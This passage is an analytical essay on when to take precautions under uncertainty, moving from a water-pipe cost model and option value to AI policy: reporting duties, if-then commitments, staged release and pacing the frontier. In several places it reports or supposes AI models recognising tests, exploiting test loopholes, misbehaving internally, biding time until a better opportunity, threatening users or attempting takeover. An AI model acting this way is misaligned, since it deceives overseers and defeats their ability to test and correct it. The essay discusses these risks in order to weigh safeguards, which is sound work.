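- s, the chance that a real hazard gives a warning in time.

Acting now costs c whether or not the plastic is poisonous. Waiting costs nothing if it is harmless. If it is poisonous, the company pays k when a warning comes in time and loses L when it doesn't. On average, acting now is better when

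c < p[sk + (1 − s)L].

Suppose there is a 2% chance (p) that a hazard is real, and that it would cause a company to lose £1,000 million (L) unless the company acts in time. Acting now costs £10 million (c), and acting after a warning costs £20 million (k). If the chance of a timely warning (s) is 90%, waiting costs an average of 0.02 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000), or £2.36 million, so the company should wait. If the chance is 30%, waiting costs an average of £14.12 million, so the company should act now. The two choices cost the same when 0.02 × (1,000 − 980s) = 10, which gives s ≈ 0.51.

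The table shows how the cost of waiting changes with s and the size of the loss. Acting now costs £10 million in every case.

| Chance of a timely warning | Average cost of waiting if the loss is £1 billion | If the loss is £10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | £0.6 million | £2.4 million |
| 90% | £2.4 million | £20.4 million |
| 50% | £10.2 million | £100.2 million |
| 30% | £14.1 million | £140.1 million |

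With the larger loss, the company should wait only if it is more than about 95% sure of a timely warning.

People arguing about precaution often disagree about p, but s can matter just as much. Acting now is worthwhile only if p is above 8.5% when s is 90%, but that threshold falls to 1.4% when s is 30%. Two chemists who put the danger at 2% and 8% should therefore both wait if s is 90% and both act if s is 30%, even though their estimates differ fourfold.

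The price of a late repair matters less than whether the repair will work. Even if replacing the pipes later cost £200 million, waiting with a 90% chance of a warning would cost only £5.6 million on average. Delay is much more dangerous when no later repair will fully work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the internet as an example. Its first protocols were written for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student released a program to count the connected machines, and it spread to between 5% and 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses it exposed remained as the network became commercial, and by then too much depended on the old design to fix them fully.

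A warning also has to lead to action. Lucy Deane's report on asbestos came early enough to save many thousands of people, but it did little good because nobody followed it up. In the model, s has to mean the chance that people both receive the warning and act on it.

### Precautions that fail or do harm

In the example so far, the precaution always works, which makes acting early look better than it often is. Suppose instead that replacing the pipes fails one time in four because the crews miss some of them. The company pays £10 million and still faces an average loss of £5 million. With a 30% chance of a warning, it would do slightly better to wait, as long as a later replacement would work.

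Precautions can also do damage, as when Germany closed nuclear reactors and burned more fossil fuel. At s = 30%, waiting would again cost less if digging up the streets did more than about £4 million of harm.

Waiting also has a hidden cost, because some warnings are false. If harmless plastic has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, the company may spend £20 million replacing good pipes. That risk adds about £2 million to the average cost of waiting.

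The hardest case is a precaution that stops people from learning whether they needed it. If the company bans the new plastic and nobody else uses it, nobody may ever discover that it was safe. If pipes made from it would have saved £1 million a year for thirty years, a mistaken ban would cost £30 million. Soaking a length of pipe in a laboratory, or laying the pipes in one street and testing the water, might settle the question for much less.

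### Option value

When people cannot undo a decision but expect to learn more about it, keeping it open has value. Arrow and Fisher worked this out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Henry in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that such a road would bring a net benefit of £10 million in its first ten years. After that, there is a 60% chance of another £100 million in benefit and a 40% chance that people will miss the forest so much that the road does £80 million of net harm. Building now is worth 10 + 60 − 32, or £38 million on average. A planner who replaces the uncertain future with its average value will think that waiting ten years is worth only 60 − 32, or £28 million, and will build now.

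But a planner who waits can find out how much people value the forest, and build only if building turns out to be worthwhile. Waiting is therefore the better choice, worth 0.6 × £100 million, or £60 million. The difference between £60 million and £28 million is the option value. Henry showed that planners who use averages in this way will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

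*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this is the value of the information that people can still use if they have not yet built. It is mathematically the same as the value of being able to postpone a business investment. The planner gains the £32 million only if there is a prospect of learning something and the freedom to act on it.

Option value does not always justify delay. If the road brought £40 million in its first ten years instead of £10 million, building at once would be worth £68 million, and the planner should go ahead. Arrow and Fisher made the same point about irreversible actions in general. Their result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices and may not hold when planners can choose how much forest to clear.

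The same reasoning can favour acting early when the effects of doing nothing may be irreversible. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) consider a polluted lake. If the authorities control the pollution and later learn that the lake was never in danger, they can lift the controls. But if they wait and the trout die out, cleaner water may not bring the trout back, because another species may have taken their place.

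Some costs of precaution are also irreversible. The OECD notes that some equipment, such as a fishing fleet, has only one use. If the lake turns out never to have needed its new treatment plant, the authorities cannot recover most of the money they spent on it. Option value therefore favours whichever choice leaves more room to change course, which may be a cheap temporary precaution rather than doing nothing or building the plant.

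Waiting is also less useful when people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out how much there is. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting it down. If going ahead is the only way to learn, the case for some development is stronger, but the right amount depends on how much a small trial would reveal, and one exploratory well may be enough.

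### The evidence dilemma

AI policy involves most of these problems at once. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The first edition, which the California report quotes, also said that a sudden leap in AI abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk afterwards.

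The dilemma worsened between the two editions. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed, which lowers s.

In 2025, several companies released new AI models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, although nobody had shown that the model was dangerous in this way. The precaution was easier to justify than a ban on the model would have been, because most users never ask about biological weapons and a company can loosen a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary.

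### How much evidence a law needs

Governments face the same choice with higher stakes, since a law is harder to withdraw than a filter. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

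Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence can stop governments from gathering it. They point out that companies decide what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining the choices that led to it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a failure that has never happened leaves no direct evidence.

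Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They also note that an article calling for a high standard of evidence did not list the ties that five of its 17 authors had to technology companies. These are good reasons to check who is asking for more evidence, but they don't show that the request is wrong, because a law based on a mistaken theory of the danger can do harm no matter who opposed it.

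Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a type of model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to delay a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to require records and reports now, because these rules are usually cheaper and produce the missing knowledge.

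The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and they too called for incident reporting and monitoring. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report, which Newsom commissioned. The report counts simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to break a system as evidence, and observes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. Like Casper and colleagues, it recommends rules that generate evidence.

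The California report also asks policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. This belongs in the act-or-wait calculation because removing instructions from a chatbot prevents little of the loss L if a criminal could find them online in ten minutes. But marginal risk may be just as hard to measure as total risk, so a government that insists on measuring it before acting could wait a long time.

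### Observing first or acting in advance

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how the AI company Google DeepMind divides risks between the two approaches. They recommend an "observe and mitigate" strategy for most risks, in which the company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems and adds stricter safeguards against those it finds. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

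Shah and colleagues reject this strategy for severe harm, which they define as harm consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Existential risks clearly count, but a crash by a self-driving car does not, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. They say society should decide where the line falls between these extremes. The company has to prepare before the evidence is clear, because it cannot wait until a severe harm has happened.

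Even so, Google DeepMind defers work on severe risks that would need abilities nobody can yet see how to build, such as risks specific to superintelligence or to an AI that edits its own weights. Defences are easier to design once researchers know how an ability will arise, and earlier work may turn out to be useless. Shah and colleagues also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI abilities will not make large jumps when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this is right, the company will have warning before a deferred risk arrives.

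In the model's terms, continuity is a reason to think s is high. But continuity does not determine how many months of warning developers will get, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a worrying ability appears three model generations before a dangerous one, and a defence takes a year to build. If a generation takes six months, developers have eighteen months and can finish the defence. If AI help cuts a generation to three months, they have nine months and cannot finish in time, even though progress has been just as smooth.

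Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect it to help both kinds of research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve tasks such as running experiments. They are less sure about later systems. Some safety work also requires steps that AI may not speed up much, such as following users for a year or getting several governments to agree.

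### Duties to report

Governments can also try to make warnings more likely. The model gives a rough limit on how much this is worth. Raising s, the chance of a timely warning, by some amount reduces the average cost of waiting by p(L − k) times that amount. For the water company, an increase of ten percentage points is worth about £2 million if the loss would be £1 billion, and about £20 million if it would be £10 billion.

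Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. Developers would have to register their most powerful models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who reveal that a company has broken the rules. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union had enacted a duty to report incidents, although others have done so since.

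Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that follows this advice may know less about its own product. Requiring every developer to record dangers addresses this problem, because a company with poor records looks worse than its competitors if courts can compare their records.

Reporting is best at revealing failures that are rare for any one company but have happened somewhere. Whistleblowers can reveal problems that a company knows about and hides. Neither helps much with a slow harm that nobody has connected to its cause, or with an irrecoverable failure that comes without earlier near misses.

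A company can also comply with reporting rules without revealing much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He also asks who would audit the reports. Another objection is that the duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues point out that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. That is a fair answer for those companies, but a small developer may have no safety staff to write the reports, so the threshold at which the duties begin matters.

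### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment ties a precaution to a measured ability. A company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. This lowers the cost of acting early, because the company pays for the safeguards only if the ability appears. Testing can also reveal the risk of an unprecedented failure before anyone is hurt, provided that somebody has thought of the ability that would make the failure possible.

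Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends making such promises while they are still vague. He thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades, and that companies should treat their early commitments like the first version of a product, which they test, find fault with and improve. He would rather critics judge companies by how often they revise their commitments and whether they resolve open questions than by how rigorous the first version is. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

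The value of the promise depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose the water company's test detects 90% of real hazards but gives a false alarm one time in five when there is none. Relying on it would cost an average of £6.3 million, less than the £10 million cost of acting now. If the test detects only half of real hazards, the average rises to £14.1 million. An AI model that recognises when it is being tested could lower the detection rate in this way. AI companies can compensate by adding safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a dangerous ability, as they did in 2025, though this means accepting more false alarms.

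If-then commitments are a poor fit for gradual disempowerment, because it can happen without any single model crossing a threshold. A test of one system would not reveal that companies and governments were slowly ceasing to need people.

The company also has to keep its promise when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. *What's Happening Now* (2026), a web page critical of Anthropic, describes how the company loosened its own policy in February 2026, after promising never to train AI without guaranteed safety measures in place. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. He may have been right, but Karnofsky's case depends on companies revising their commitments as they learn about risk, and this revision responded to competition. A promise that a company can withdraw as the danger approaches raises s much less than it first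 seemed to.

### Staged release

In a staged release, an AI developer gives a model to a few people, looks for problems and then gives it to more people. This suits failures that people can discover only through use, because nobody can fully predict in a laboratory what millions of users will try.

Staged release works best for failures that are fairly common and quick to appear. Suppose a model fails seriously once in 100,000 uses. A first stage of 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of showing the problem, but a second stage of a million uses should produce about ten failures. If the developer went straight to a billion uses, there could be 10,000 failures. If a harm takes ten years to appear, stages that last a few months would reveal almost nothing.

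Releasing a model in stages can also reduce the harm itself. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because it considered the model too good at finding weaknesses in software (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). If software maintainers get such a model first, they can fix the weaknesses before attackers find them. A US executive order in June required officials to design a voluntary scheme giving the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them (EM360Tech, 2026).

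The delay costs developers money and keeps useful tools from everyone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company much of its lead over its rivals. The delay also lets the developer or the government choose who benefits first. The early users may be unusually careful, in which case their experience is weak evidence of what happens when careless or malicious people get access.

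Most importantly, the first stage may come too late. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during training and internal use, before any public release. An AI able to take over might try from inside the company that built it. Amodei now proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model, begin using it internally or release it.

### Slowing down so that learning can keep up

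Amodei (2026) also argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He called current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and thought that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

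In November, Amodei made the proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would bar a much more capable model from helping to build the next frontier models for a fixed period after its arrival, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety research would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators could also block a model that crossed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei did not specify the thresholds.

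A wait between finishing an AI model and using it to build the next one is meant to keep people involved as AI takes over more of this work. If a new model starts on its successor the day it is finished, it could pass on a hidden fault before anyone finds it. Waiting gives researchers time to look for the fault while they can still go back to an older model.

How much researchers would find depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a new model for 90 days and sees no serious failure. By the rule of three, it can then rule out rates above about one failure in 30,000 days of use by a single copy. That would be useful, but a million copies failing at just under that rate would still produce about 33 failures a day. Ninety days is also too short to reveal most slow harms. And if a model behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity, it can wait another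 three months. Researchers would need to use the time for experiments that might expose such a model, because watching it would not be enough.

Anthropic's own commitment is much shorter. It will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that companies can use extra time well, although the number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

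Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14 days are almost useless. He calculates that if people lose control of AI after six more generations of models, the waits will have delayed it by 84 days in total. The same calculation for the proposed law gives between 360 and 540 days, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Both totals assume that no progress happens during the waits. Developers could keep using older models for research, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

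Outsiders would also find it hard to check a voluntary wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Safety work can be hard to separate from capability work, because a better method for finding a model's mistakes may also help make the model more capable. Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's, who could check such things. Mowshowitz welcomes the idea but says the access companies have given so far falls short of this.

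A bigger problem is that a company that waits may fall behind its competitors. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Critics called this unworkable. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the September essay, reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's President Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". A law would solve part of the problem by binding every company in one country, and keeping the wait short gives foreign rivals less time to get ahead.

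Others want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He also expects AI to cure diseases, and his own father died of one that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

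That last reason belongs in c, the downside of taking precautions now, which includes the deaths of people waiting for a treatment. But if the danger is an irrecoverable failure, L is so large that even a slightly higher chance of a timely warning could justify a long delay. The case for a longer wait is therefore strongest if researchers can name the experiments they would run in the extra months and say which results would lead them to stop.
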